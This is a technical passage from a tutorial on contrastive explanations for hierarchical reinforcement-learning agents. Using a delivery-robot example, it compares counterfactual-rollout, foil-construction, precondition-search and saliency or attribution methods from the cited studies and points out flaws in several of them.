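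With a gate, or with options that the agent can interrupt, the agent may abandon the foil almost immediately. If we force a gate to activate DELIVER for one time step, for example, it may switch back to CHARGE at the next. The two runs then differ by a few centimetres of driving, and we learn almost nothing about delivering. We therefore have to hold the foil for longer and state how long.

The answer can depend heavily on which policy acts next. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to steer a spaceship through a 10-by-10 grid. The task has three stages: the ship has to escape from a corner with four black holes nearby, collect a shield, and then enter a wormhole that destroys any ship without a shield.

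For each state and primitive action, Muñoz and colleagues counted how often the agent took the action, $T_t$, and how many of those occasions belonged to a successful attempt, $T_s$. They used the ratio as a probability of success:

$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

In one cell near the black holes, the ship moves down, and a user asks why it didn't go left. The agent uses a template to answer that going left would have given it a 25 per cent chance of escaping, compared with 60 per cent for going down.

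These figures come from training, when the agent had an exploration rate of 0.7, which normally means that it picks a random action 70 per cent of the time. After the ship moved down, it was between two black holes and could easily move into one by chance, which the trained ship would not do. The best route that Muñoz and colleagues report goes down twice from this cell and out of the danger zone. A ship that first went left could come back and take the same route, escaping in four moves instead of two. So if the trained agent acts after the foil, the right explanation is probably "Going left would have taken me two extra moves" rather than "Going left would probably have destroyed me."

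This is one of the few explanation studies with a hierarchical task, but its stages run in a fixed order. No selector chooses between escaping and fetching the shield, so all the explanations contrast primitive actions within one stage.

Muñoz and colleagues also averaged the success probabilities from the three stages to get a figure for the whole mission, but this average is not the chance of completing all three. If the ship has a 0.6 chance of escaping, then a 0.5 chance of reaching the shield and a 0.8 chance of reaching the wormhole, the average is 0.63, but the chance of getting home is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. Averaging can also make the contrast between two choices look smaller. If the chance of escaping is 0.25 instead, the average falls only to 0.52, while the chance of getting home falls to 0.10.

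The average also combines situations that should be kept separate. Moving up into the wormhole gets the ship home in the third stage but destroys it in the second, so someone who asks about that move needs to know which stage the ship was in, just as someone who asks about a left turn needs to know whether the robot was charging or delivering.

### When should the comparison stop?

Options last for different lengths of time, so the result depends on when we look. Here is how the robot's two runs might compare under three stopping rules:

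| When we stop | The run that began with CHARGE | The run that began with DELIVER |
|---|---|---|
| When each option ends | After 45 minutes: full battery, parcel still on board | After 6 minutes: parcel delivered, battery almost flat |
| After 10 minutes | On the charger, parcel still on board | Parcel delivered, robot stranded in a corridor |
| After two hours | Parcel delivered, robot working normally | Parcel delivered, robot still stranded |

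If we stop each run when its option ends, choosing CHARGE over DELIVER looks like a mistake, because the stranding happens after DELIVER has ended and the selector is back in control. It's usually better to stop both runs at the same time, late enough for the longer option to have ended and its benefits to appear. Discounted returns handle unequal durations automatically, but the person waiting for the parcel won't find them very informative.

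*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) shows users such comparisons as pairs of short clips called *contrastive highlights*. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes the method at greater length, names it COViz and applies it to flat agents that drive on a simulated motorway. At every state in a run, the program forces the agent's second-best action and then follows the normal policy for a few steps. It stores the result, reloads the state and continues with the preferred action. The user sees the agent's car in green and the car that took the second-best action as a red rectangle moving away from it.

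Amitai and colleagues chose a clip length of seven steps. With too few steps, the two cars don't have time to diverge, and with too many, the clip depends more on later situations than on the choice being explained. When the choice is between options, seven time steps might be too few for the robot to leave the room.

The default foil can be unsuitable too. In the low-battery state, the robot's second-best option was RETURN TO DEPOT, so the program would show it going back there. The person who wants their parcel would have to ask again. COViz can in principle take a foil chosen by the user, but Amitai and colleagues left this for future work.

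Since every state gives a pair of clips, the program needs to decide which ones to show. It ranks each state $s_i$ by how much the agent's own value estimates differ at the ends of the two clips:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \big|\,V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\,\big|$$

Here $p$ is the fact, $q$ is the foil and $k$ is the number of steps. Amitai and colleagues describe this as the estimated loss from choosing the foil, but the formula omits rewards that the agent earns during the clips. Suppose the CHARGE clip ends in a state worth 5, and the DELIVER clip ends in a state worth −4 after the robot earns 7 for handing over the parcel. The formula gives a difference of 9. If we count the 7 and ignore discounting, CHARGE is ahead by only 2. Options often earn their main reward just before they end, so a version for hierarchical policies should include these rewards.

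Clips don't show the reason for a choice, as both papers acknowledge, so users have to infer it from what they see. Amitai and colleagues therefore combine the clips with reward decomposition, so that users see both the outcomes and the kinds of reward the agent expected.

### When no sub-policy matches the question

DELIVER can serve as a foil because someone built it as a sub-policy. But a person might ask, "Why didn't you go along the west corridor until you reached the lift, and then up?", and the robot may have no sub-policy that matches that route.

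van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn a question like this into a new policy. Their example is a flat agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. They keep the agent's learned action values $Q_t$ and add a second set, $Q_I$, that favours the actions in the question:

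$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The agent then picks actions from $Q_f$ in its usual way. To obtain $Q_I$, the method simulates the agent and gives it a bonus whenever it does what the user described. The bonus shrinks with the distance $d$ between the simulated state and the state the question was about:

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

The bonus falls to 37 per cent of its full value at a distance of $\sigma$, about 2 per cent at $2\sigma$, and almost nothing at $3\sigma$. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy. We choose $\sigma$ to set how long the foil lasts. Another setting determines whether the agent must take the suggested action at once or may take a detour that gives it more chances to do so later.

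Van der Waa and colleagues' printed formula for the bonus seems to have a sign error. It multiplies $w$ by the immediate reward of the foil action minus that of the learned action. If the foil action earns −5 and the learned action −1, the bonus is negative and pushes the agent away from the foil. The subtraction must be reversed to make the foil attractive.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn questions into foils. They tested their system on a flat agent that controls two pumps in order to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. A user can ask for three types of foil:

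- a fixed action held for a period, such as setting pump 1 to 2.5 volts;
- a different style of behaviour, such as "more conservative" or "opposite";
- a different policy, such as a simple on-off controller, for which a language model writes the code.

In the paper's examples, the foil controls the pumps from second 4,000 to second 4,200, and then the original policy takes over again. For a change of style, the system modifies the agent's original actions. To make them more conservative, it moves each new action only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the previous new action to the original one:

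$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big(a_t^{\text{orig}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the pumps respond slowly, and with $\alpha$ above 1 they overreact. In one test, a user asked what the opposite behaviour would have done, because the water level in the first tank had briefly moved away from its target. In simulation, the opposite behaviour reduced this deviation in the first tank but increased it in the second, making control worse overall.

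The best language model assigned 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. Most of the errors involved questions about behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which could fit more than one type. A hierarchical agent would need a further category, because "Why didn't you turn right?" can be about the selector or the sub-policy. Writing a whole policy is riskier than forcing an existing one to run, because the code may not do what the user asked. Kim and colleagues had one language model check the resulting behaviour and another suggest corrections, which greatly reduced failures.

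### Outcomes in the user's terms

A simulated run is a long list of coordinates and sensor readings, which is hard to read, so van der Waa and colleagues train classifiers to recognise situations and outcomes a person would care about, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". They simulate the learned policy and the foil, describe both runs in these terms and report the differences.

The basic explanation from van der Waa and colleagues lists consequences that occur under the learned policy but not under the foil. For the robot, suppose that CHARGE leads to "docked" and "delivered", while DELIVER leads to "delivered" and "stranded". Only "docked" is unique to CHARGE, so the explanation would be that the robot charged because it would then be docked. This leaves out the main reason, which is that the robot would otherwise have been stranded. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer a longer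 version that lists the unique consequences of both policies, and we clearly need it here.

Even the longer version leaves out the delay. "Delivered" occurs on both sides and cancels out, although one delivery takes 6 minutes and the other 50. We could fix this with more specific outcomes, such as "delivered within 15 minutes".

If the environment is random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating only the most likely next state at each step. This gives a single run that is easy to follow, but it can leave out a serious risk. If DELIVER has a 30 per cent chance of ending with a flat battery, the most likely run may not include a flat battery, and the explanation would then omit the reason for charging. Running the simulation with many random seeds and counting the outcomes avoids this problem.

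### Foils that could not start or had no training

If DELIVER could not start because the robot had no parcel on board, we should say so instead of forcing its sub-policy to run.

A foil may also be available in a state where it was never trained. Suppose DELIVER has only ever run with the battery above 30 per cent, and we force it to start at 12 per cent. Its neural network would receive inputs unlike its training data, so the simulated robot might drive in circles. "If I had tried to deliver, I would have driven in circles" may be true of this robot, but it doesn't mean that delivering was a bad idea. We could train DELIVER further from such states and simulate it again, but we would then be explaining what a better robot could have done.

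If DELIVER rarely ran in similar states during training, the predicted outcome may be unreliable. This is a greater concern if we have no simulator and use a transition model learned from the agent's experience, as van der Waa and colleagues suggest. The model will be least reliable in states the agent rarely visited, and the foil often leads to those states.

### Explaining why a foil fails or costs more

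A user who sees a foil fail may still not know why, just as someone who watches a game character die may not know what killed it. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) gives the explanation in concepts that the user supplies. The user proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the system simulates it to see whether it fails or has a higher cost. If the alternative is at least as good, the agent could switch to it.

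Their main example is a modified version of the game Montezuma's Revenge. The character has to fetch a key, and its plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user proposes two alternatives:

- *Walk left instead of jumping.* The character would run into the skull. The system explains that "move left" failed because its precondition "skull not on left" was false.
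- *Attack the skull instead of jumping.* This works but is expensive. The system explains that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

Each concept, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on left", has a classifier that detects whether it holds in a game state. To find the missing precondition, the system starts with every concept that was absent when the action failed. It then takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries the failed action in the states it reaches. If the action works in a state where a concept is absent, the system rules out that concept as a precondition.

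Suppose three concepts were absent when "move left" failed: "skull not on left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". In one sampled state, the character moves left along an empty platform without being on a ladder or holding the key, so the system rules out those two concepts and "skull not on left" remains. If it rules out all three, it reports that the user's list of concepts is incomplete, which is better than giving a wrong reason.

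The search for a cost explanation is different, because several steps of the foil may add to the cost. For a set of concepts $C$ and an action $a$, Sreedharan and colleagues define an abstract cost, the lowest cost of $a$ in any state where all those concepts hold:

$$c_{\text{abs}}(C,a) = \min\{\, c(s,a) : C \text{ holds in } s \,\}$$

The system estimates this minimum from sampled states. It starts with at most one concept per step and picks the concept that guarantees the highest cost. If the guaranteed costs for all steps add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, the explanation is complete. Otherwise, it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on. In the example, one concept is enough because 500 is more than 20.

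A concept can survive the search by coincidence, so the system also calculates a confidence. Let $q$ be the probability that a concept is a precondition before we look at a new state, and $p$ the fraction of all states in which the concept holds. If the action works in the new state and the concept holds there, the probability becomes

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + p\,(1-q)}$$

One such observation raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.91 for a concept that holds in 10 per cent of states, but only to 0.53 for one that holds in 90 per cent, because we would expect to see that concept anyway.

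Sreedharan and colleagues tested the system on four impossible foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on several variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and it found the correct reason every time. But its confidence was just above 0.5 for the three foils on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, where the missing preconditions were very common conditions. Its confidence was 0.86 for the fourth foil and above 0.99 for the cost explanations in Sokoban. A user who demanded high confidence would have received no explanation for three of the four impossible foils.

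The Montezuma tests were also fairly easy, because Sreedharan and colleagues chose the foils themselves and wrote the ten concepts for each screen, making sure these covered the failures. For Sokoban they collected concepts from students who had played the game, which is closer to real use. Sampling also can't separate two concepts that always occur together. For example, if a light on the robot is on whenever it has a parcel, "parcel light on" will look as much like a precondition for DELIVER as "parcel on board" does.

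### From preconditions to initiation sets

The same search might explain why a selector could not have chosen DELIVER, because an initiation set describes where an option can start, much as a precondition describes where an action can happen. In an appendix, Sreedharan and colleagues propose treating an option's preconditions as a description of its initiation set, and replacing the cost of a single action with the expected cost over the option's whole duration. They didn't test the idea, so its use for hierarchical policies is an inference.

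*Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) describes an earlier proof by George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez that an agent planning with options needs a symbol for each option's initiation set, plus enough symbols to work out which states each option may end in. A sequence of options is feasible if every state in which one option may end lies in the initiation set of the next. We could therefore reject "deliver, then return to the depot with the parcel" because DELIVER ends without a parcel on board.

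In some hierarchical agents, the parallel holds by design. The "symbolic options" in *Creativity of AI* (2021) can start only when their explicit preconditions are met. If the preconditions use concepts that the user understands, we can read the reason directly from them.

In general, though, an initiation set and a termination condition don't guarantee success. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, warns that they are not interchangeable with symbolic preconditions and successful effects. For example, DELIVER may be able to start with the battery at 12 per cent and may end in a corridor when the battery runs out, having started and ended correctly without delivering the parcel. A charged battery is then a condition for delivering successfully but not for starting DELIVER, so it would be wrong to explain the robot's choice by saying it had no alternative.

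For option-critic agents, whose options can start in every state, an explanation can only compare costs. When outcomes are random, the lowest cost of DELIVER in any simulated run comes from a lucky run, so even a very risky delivery might have a low guaranteed cost, which is a good reason to use the expected cost instead. For random environments, Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest explaining the worst, best or most likely run of the foil, and the person should be told which one is being explained.

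### Composite skills and single tools

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language-model agents, branches between a longer skill and a shorter action in much the same way. These agents complete tasks by calling tools, and *CIPO* combines frequent sequences of calls into composite skills, such as "list the folder, then read a file". An agent has to choose between a skill, which resembles an option, and a single tool call, which resembles a primitive action.

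In a preliminary analysis, skills led to better results in 37 per cent of the states that Li and colleagues examined and single tools in 21 per cent, with little difference in the rest. Agents trained in the ordinary way did not learn to tell these cases apart. CIPO therefore adds a comparison during training:

1. The agent completes a task.
2. The program finds the first point where the agent could have used a skill instead of a single tool, or the other way round.
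3. It returns to that point, forces the alternative, and lets the same agent finish the task.
4. It rewards the better of the two choices and penalises the other, in proportion to the difference in reward up to a fixed limit.

To choose the foil, the program replaces a skill with its first tool, and a single tool with the shortest suitable skill that contains it. If it can't fill in the inputs a skill needs, it rejects that foil and looks for another. If a skill fails partway, control returns to the agent with the partial results, so a failed foil doesn't automatically end the run.

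The average success rate across three benchmarks and two language models was 36.5 per cent with CIPO, up from 29.3 per cent for agents that had skills but no such comparisons. Both kinds of agent had the same number of training runs per task, because the forced runs replace ordinary ones. When Li and colleagues kept the forced runs but removed the reward for the better choice, the success rate was 31.7 per cent. This suggests that most of the gain came from rewarding the better choice rather than from the forced runs alone.

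Li and colleagues use these comparisons for training, not explanation, but the stored pairs of runs could help answer "Why did you read the file directly rather than list the folder first?" The pairs would be weak evidence on their own because each has only one run per choice, so the difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues say that the difference is not a standalone causal estimate. The reward also includes a bonus for using relevant skills, so a skill could score higher without doing the task any better. An explanation would have to compare the task results without that bonus.

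## How does a contrastive explanation differ from a saliency map or feature attribution?

Suppose the delivery robot's selector is a neural network, and a saliency map highlights the battery reading. The map shows that the reading affected the network's output, but not whether the low battery counted in favour of charging or against delivering, which is what the person waiting for the parcel wants to know.

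*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output, and a *saliency map* displays such scores over an image. These methods differ from a contrastive explanation partly in which output we choose to explain, which is easy to change. The other difference is harder to remove, because scores over the input can't describe what happens after the choice. The research below is on image classifiers, game-playing programs and flat agents, so applying it to selectors is an inference.

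### Three ways to score the input

A network that chooses among several alternatives usually computes a score $z_i for each one. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, just as a soft gate turns its scores into weights.

The simplest attribution is the *gradient* of a score with respect to each input feature $x_f$:

$$A_f = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_f}$$

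It answers the question "How quickly would this score change if we changed this feature slightly?"

*Perturbation* methods hide part of the input and measure how the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of a game screen and compared all the scores before and after:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \big( z_j(x) - z_j(x^{(f)}) \big)^2$$

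Here $x^{(f)}$ is the screen with region $f$ blurred, so this method measures how much the scores change when the network's input has less detail in that region. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this to gradients because a gradient can point towards images that would never occur in the game.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff $v(C)$ is the probability of the choice when the policy knows only the features in the set $C$. With $F$ for the set of all features, the share of feature $f$ is

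$$\phi_f = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{f\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[ v(C \cup \{f\}) - v(C) \big]$$

To find $v(C)$, we average the policy over the states that match the current one on the features in $C$, giving more weight to states the agent visits often. Suppose the robot's probability of choosing CHARGE is 0.3 with no features fixed, 0.6 with only the battery level fixed, 0.4 with only the deadline fixed and 0.8 with both fixed. Fixing the battery level adds 0.3 if we do it first and 0.4 if we do it second, so its share is the average, 0.35. The deadline's share is 0.15, and the two shares add up to the whole increase of 0.5.

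According to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shapley values divide among the features the change in an action's probability from when no features are known to when all are known. They therefore compare this state with the agent's typical behaviour, which explains why charging is unusually likely now rather than why the agent charges instead of delivering.

Shapley values can also divide up the expected return instead of a probability. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the two attributions can differ, since a feature can influence what an agent does without affecting the outcome. If two corridors to the charger are equally good and the robot picks one by the colour of the floor, the colour affects which corridor it takes but not its expected return.

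### What is the choice compared with?

Suppose the robot's selector adds up three features, each of which is 1 when true and 0 when false. All three are true now, so each weight is also the feature's contribution to the score:

| Feature | CHARGE | DELIVER | RETURN TO DEPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is clear | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| The battery is low | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| The deadline has not passed | +1 | +1 | −1 |
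| Total score | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The gradient of the score for CHARGE is largest for the clear corridor. But a clear corridor helps all three sub-policies equally, so it can't explain why the robot chose one over the others. An attribution to a single score has no foil, so it can't meet Lipton's difference condition except by chance.

The perturbation formula also gives the highest saliency here to the only feature that makes no difference to the choice. Removing the clear corridor lowers every score by 3, which gives a saliency of 13.5, compared with 4.5 for the battery and 1.5 for the deadline. Squaring the changes removes their signs, so the map shows where the evidence is but not which sub-policy it counted against.

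In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) proved more generally that if we add the same function $g(x)$ to every score, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g(x)$. We could therefore give a network almost any gradient map without changing its behaviour. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to use this trick to radically alter a classifier's heatmap.

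Option values are less arbitrary, because adding $g(x)$ to all of them would make them wrong as forecasts. But the gradient of $Q(s,\text{CHARGE})$ explains only the value of charging, which might be high even in a state where delivering has a higher value.

We can introduce a comparison by attributing the logarithm of the choice's probability instead. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, its gradient is

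$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

This compares the choice with a probability-weighted average of all the choices, including itself. If we separate out the choice itself, we get

$$\nabla \log p_i = (1-p_i)\Big( \nabla z_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{1-p_i} \nabla z_j \Big)$$

The foil is now an average of the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1-p_i$ makes the gradient small when the selector's probability $p_i$ is close to 1.

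For a named foil, we can attribute the difference $z_i - z_j$, which equals $\log(p_i/p_j)$. Any function added to both scores cancels. We made the same subtraction for the Reacher gate, where the attribution was exact because the scores were linear. In a deep network, the gradient describes how the difference changes accurately only for small changes to the current input.

Here are the gradients for the robot with each target:

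| Feature | Score for CHARGE | Log-probability of CHARGE | CHARGE rather than DELIVER | CHARGE rather than RETURN TO DEPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is clear | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The battery is low | 2 | 0.13 | 3 | 0 |
| The deadline has not passed | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 2 |

The log-probability correctly gives no weight to the corridor, but it ranks the deadline above the battery. This is because RETURN TO DEPOT, with a probability of 11 per cent against 4 per cent for DELIVER, makes up 73 per cent of the foil. The person waiting for the parcel asked about DELIVER, and the deadline is irrelevant to that question.

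The action-contrasting measure of Rachum and colleagues is the difference between two probabilities, here $p_{\text{CHARGE}} - p_{\text{DELIVER}}$. It includes a foil, but other sub-policies can still affect it. Its gradient is 0.23 for the battery and 0.18 for the deadline. The deadline affects the measure because a passed deadline would move probability from both sub-policies to RETURN TO DEPOT. The difference between the two sub-policies' scores doesn't depend on other sub-policies in this way.

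Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the target matters in practice. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that ordinary heatmaps for a classifier's two most likely answers were often nearly the same, since both highlighted the object in the picture. They replaced these with a *weighted contrast*, the expression in the large brackets above. They then used each kind of map to find the parts of bird photographs that favoured the second most likely species, and blurred the rest. That species' average share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary maps, and to 0.78 with contrastive ones.

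In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test and got 0.46 and 0.76. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, but they did reproduce the numerical advantage.

Wang and Wang criticise contrasts with a single rival because the maps for the top two classes are then exact opposites and contain nothing about the third. This is appropriate when someone has named a foil, because whatever favours CHARGE over DELIVER counts equally against choosing DELIVER over CHARGE.

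### The early Atari maps and what tests found

Saliency maps became popular in reinforcement learning partly through the Atari work of Greydanus and colleagues. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. From watching the game, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent down and then aimed high. But the maps suggested that, while preparing the shot, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

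In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. Greydanus and colleagues found that the tunnel's location became salient when the agent started to dig and stayed salient until it finished. This suggests that such agents aim to dig tunnels but doesn't prove it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this kind of reasoning. They first collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then trained their own agents and used a version of the Atari games in which they could change the state of the game itself, rather than just the pixels:

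- In Breakout, they moved the tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the new tunnel should have been about as salient as the old one. It was less salient further left and more salient further right, so the effect depended on location.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Fixing, reversing or randomising the score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps barely changed.
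- Also in Amidar, nearby enemies seemed more salient than distant ones. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on saliency.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain it on their own. In the game Amidar, the agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but similar maps accompanied very different behaviour. If a saliency map highlights the robot's battery reading, that is a reason to change the battery level in a simulator and see whether the selector switches to DELIVER.

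### Maps for a particular action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tried to make perturbation maps specific to the action the agent chose. In one chess example, White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, and removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better. Earlier methods therefore highlighted both pieces, although neither is involved in the trap.

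Their method, SARFA, applies softmax to the action values and measures two effects of removing a feature. The first is $\Delta p$, the drop in the chosen action's probability. The second is $D$, a measure of how much the probabilities of the *other* actions change relative to one another (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). SARFA combines them as

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S_f = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

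A feature is salient only if removing it makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the balance among the alternatives mostly unchanged.

SARFA contrasts the choice with all the alternatives together, which can hide the reason for preferring it to a particular one. In the robot example, SARFA correctly gives the clear corridor a saliency of 0. But it gives the battery 0.45 and the deadline 0.50, although removing the battery feature lowers the probability of CHARGE slightly more than removing the deadline does. The battery scores lower because it affects DELIVER and RETURN TO DEPOT differently, and that difference is why it matters to someone who asks about DELIVER.

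Puri and colleagues tested saliency maps on 40 chess players, who solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with maps from SARFA. With maps from two earlier methods, including one by Greydanus and colleagues, they solved only 41 and 25 per cent. So a map that highlights the wrong pieces can be worse than no map. The puzzles tested whether the maps helped people find a good move, not whether the maps matched the chess engine's calculation.

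Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, went further and trained a separate network, called VisionMask, to produce contrastive maps. It works as follows:

1. Record the screens a trained agent sees and the actions it chooses.
2. For each screen, VisionMask produces one mask per possible action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. Use each mask to keep some pixels and replace the others with background. Do the same with the inverse of the mask.
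4. Show the masked screens to the agent, whose own network stays fixed, and use its scores to improve the masks.

Let $a$ be the action that the agent chose, and let $z_{ij}$ be its score for action $j$ when it sees the screen through the mask for action $i$. Apart from a constant factor, the contrastive part of the training minimises the sum of

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

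The first term rewards a mask for $a$ that makes the agent prefer $a$ to the other actions. The second rewards masks for the other actions that hide the evidence for $a$. A third term pushes the agent towards choosing evenly among all actions when it sees only the discarded pixels, and a fourth keeps the masks small.

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on flat agents in six environments: four video games, a driving simulation and a 3D shooting game. They compared it with SARFA, with Greydanus and colleagues' method, and with three methods designed for image classifiers (LIME, RISE and Explainer). *Accuracy* is how often the agent chooses the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. *Insertion* measures how quickly the action's probability rises as we add pixels in order of importance. Both are percentages, and higher is better.

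| Environment | Accuracy: VisionMask | Accuracy: best of the others | Accuracy: SARFA | Insertion: VisionMask | Insertion: best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 92.2 | 16.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.3 | 27.9 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| MsPacman | 98.7 | 97.6 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
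| Highway | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask scored best on both measures in every environment, though often by a small margin. It also scored best on *deletion*, which removes the important pixels first, in every environment except Super Mario Bros, where RISE scored 18.9 and VisionMask scored 20.4 (lower is better).

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate VisionMask's advantage, because VisionMask and Explainer both learn to produce masks that preserve the agent's choice, while SARFA's maps were not designed to be used as masks. RISE also reached 80 to 93 per cent accuracy, even though its maps are so uniform that they highlight almost nothing.

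The contrastive training itself seems to help. The closest competitor, Explainer, also learns its masks, but it treats all the unchosen classes as one group and limits mask size differently. When Zuo and colleagues replaced VisionMask's size limit with Explainer's on Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score fell only from 67.6 to 64.3, still far above Explainer's 49.0.

The VisionMask study also edited screens to check individual maps. In one example, Mario moves left and VisionMask highlights a piranha plant. When the plant is removed, the agent jumps right. This gives a real contrast between two actions, but the foil is whatever the agent does after the edit. In a survey of 63 people, over 89 per cent said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, but the survey did not test whether they could predict those decisions.

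Applied to a selector, VisionMask would produce one mask for each sub-policy. Comparing the masks for CHARGE and DELIVER may not answer "Why CHARGE rather than DELIVER?", because in a state where the robot chose CHARGE, training only requires the DELIVER mask to hide the evidence for charging. A blank mask might do that, even though it contains no evidence for delivering. The second training term also compares scores across different inputs, so adding a function $g(x)$ to every score could change the masks without changing the policy.

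### What even a contrastive map leaves out

Suppose we attribute $z_{\text{CHARGE}} - z_{\text{DELIVER}}$ and find that the whole difference comes from the battery reading. As with a linear gate, this identifies the input that separated the two sub-policies, but not the consequences or purpose of the choice. These are even harder to guess from a highlighted patch of corridor than from a named feature.

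The saliency map also doesn't show how long the choice will last. Saliency methods for flat agents don't need to show this, because each choice lasts only one step.

Commitment also makes it easy to explain the wrong moment, because the selector's network will produce a map for any camera frame, even one from halfway to the charger, when the selector made no choice. To explain why the selector chose CHARGE, we have to use the input from when it made that choice. To explain a primitive action, we would instead attribute the sub-policy's scores, and to explain the end of an option, we would attribute the termination probability.

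A saliency map also does not show whether the foil was available. The network may still compute a score for DELIVER when the robot has no parcel, and subtracting that score will produce a plausible map. SARFA has a related problem because it compares only actions that are legal both before and after it removes a feature. If removing the parcel makes DELIVER unavailable, SARFA drops DELIVER from the calculation and gives the parcel no credit for making delivery possible.

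### When attribution is worth using

Despite these gaps, attribution has some advantages. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Perturbation is slower, but it took only a few hundred runs of the network for the small Atari screens of Greydanus and colleagues. Neither method needs a simulator, a decomposed reward or any record of what happened after the choice, so we can apply them to a selector that someone else trained.

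Attribution can also reveal that an agent depends on something irrelevant. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games, encoding the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with correct hints and others with random ones. Both groups played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the saliency maps clearly showed that the agents with correct hints relied on them.

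In a survey of 31 students, 48 per cent initially thought that the Breakout agent with correct hints had the more robust strategy, while 35 per cent chose the other agent. After seeing the saliency maps, 26 per cent chose the agent with hints and 58 per cent chose the other.

A comparison of values could miss that the selector is relying on the wrong feature of its input. Suppose the robot's battery was usually low in the evening during training, when a cleaning trolley stood in the corridor. The selector might learn to charge whenever it sees the trolley. A reward difference would give the danger of a flat battery as the reason, because the network predicts that danger when the trolley is there. Attributing the same difference in value to input features could highlight the trolley, and we could then move it to check whether the choice depends on it.

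The methods so far therefore answer different questions and fail in different ways:

| Explanation | Question | What it needs | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to one score | What affects the score for CHARGE? | The network and its input | Scores over the input | Highlights features that help every sub-policy |
| Attribution to the log-probability | What favours CHARGE over the likely alternatives? | The network and its input | Signed scores over the input | Explains the closest rival instead of the foil the person meant |
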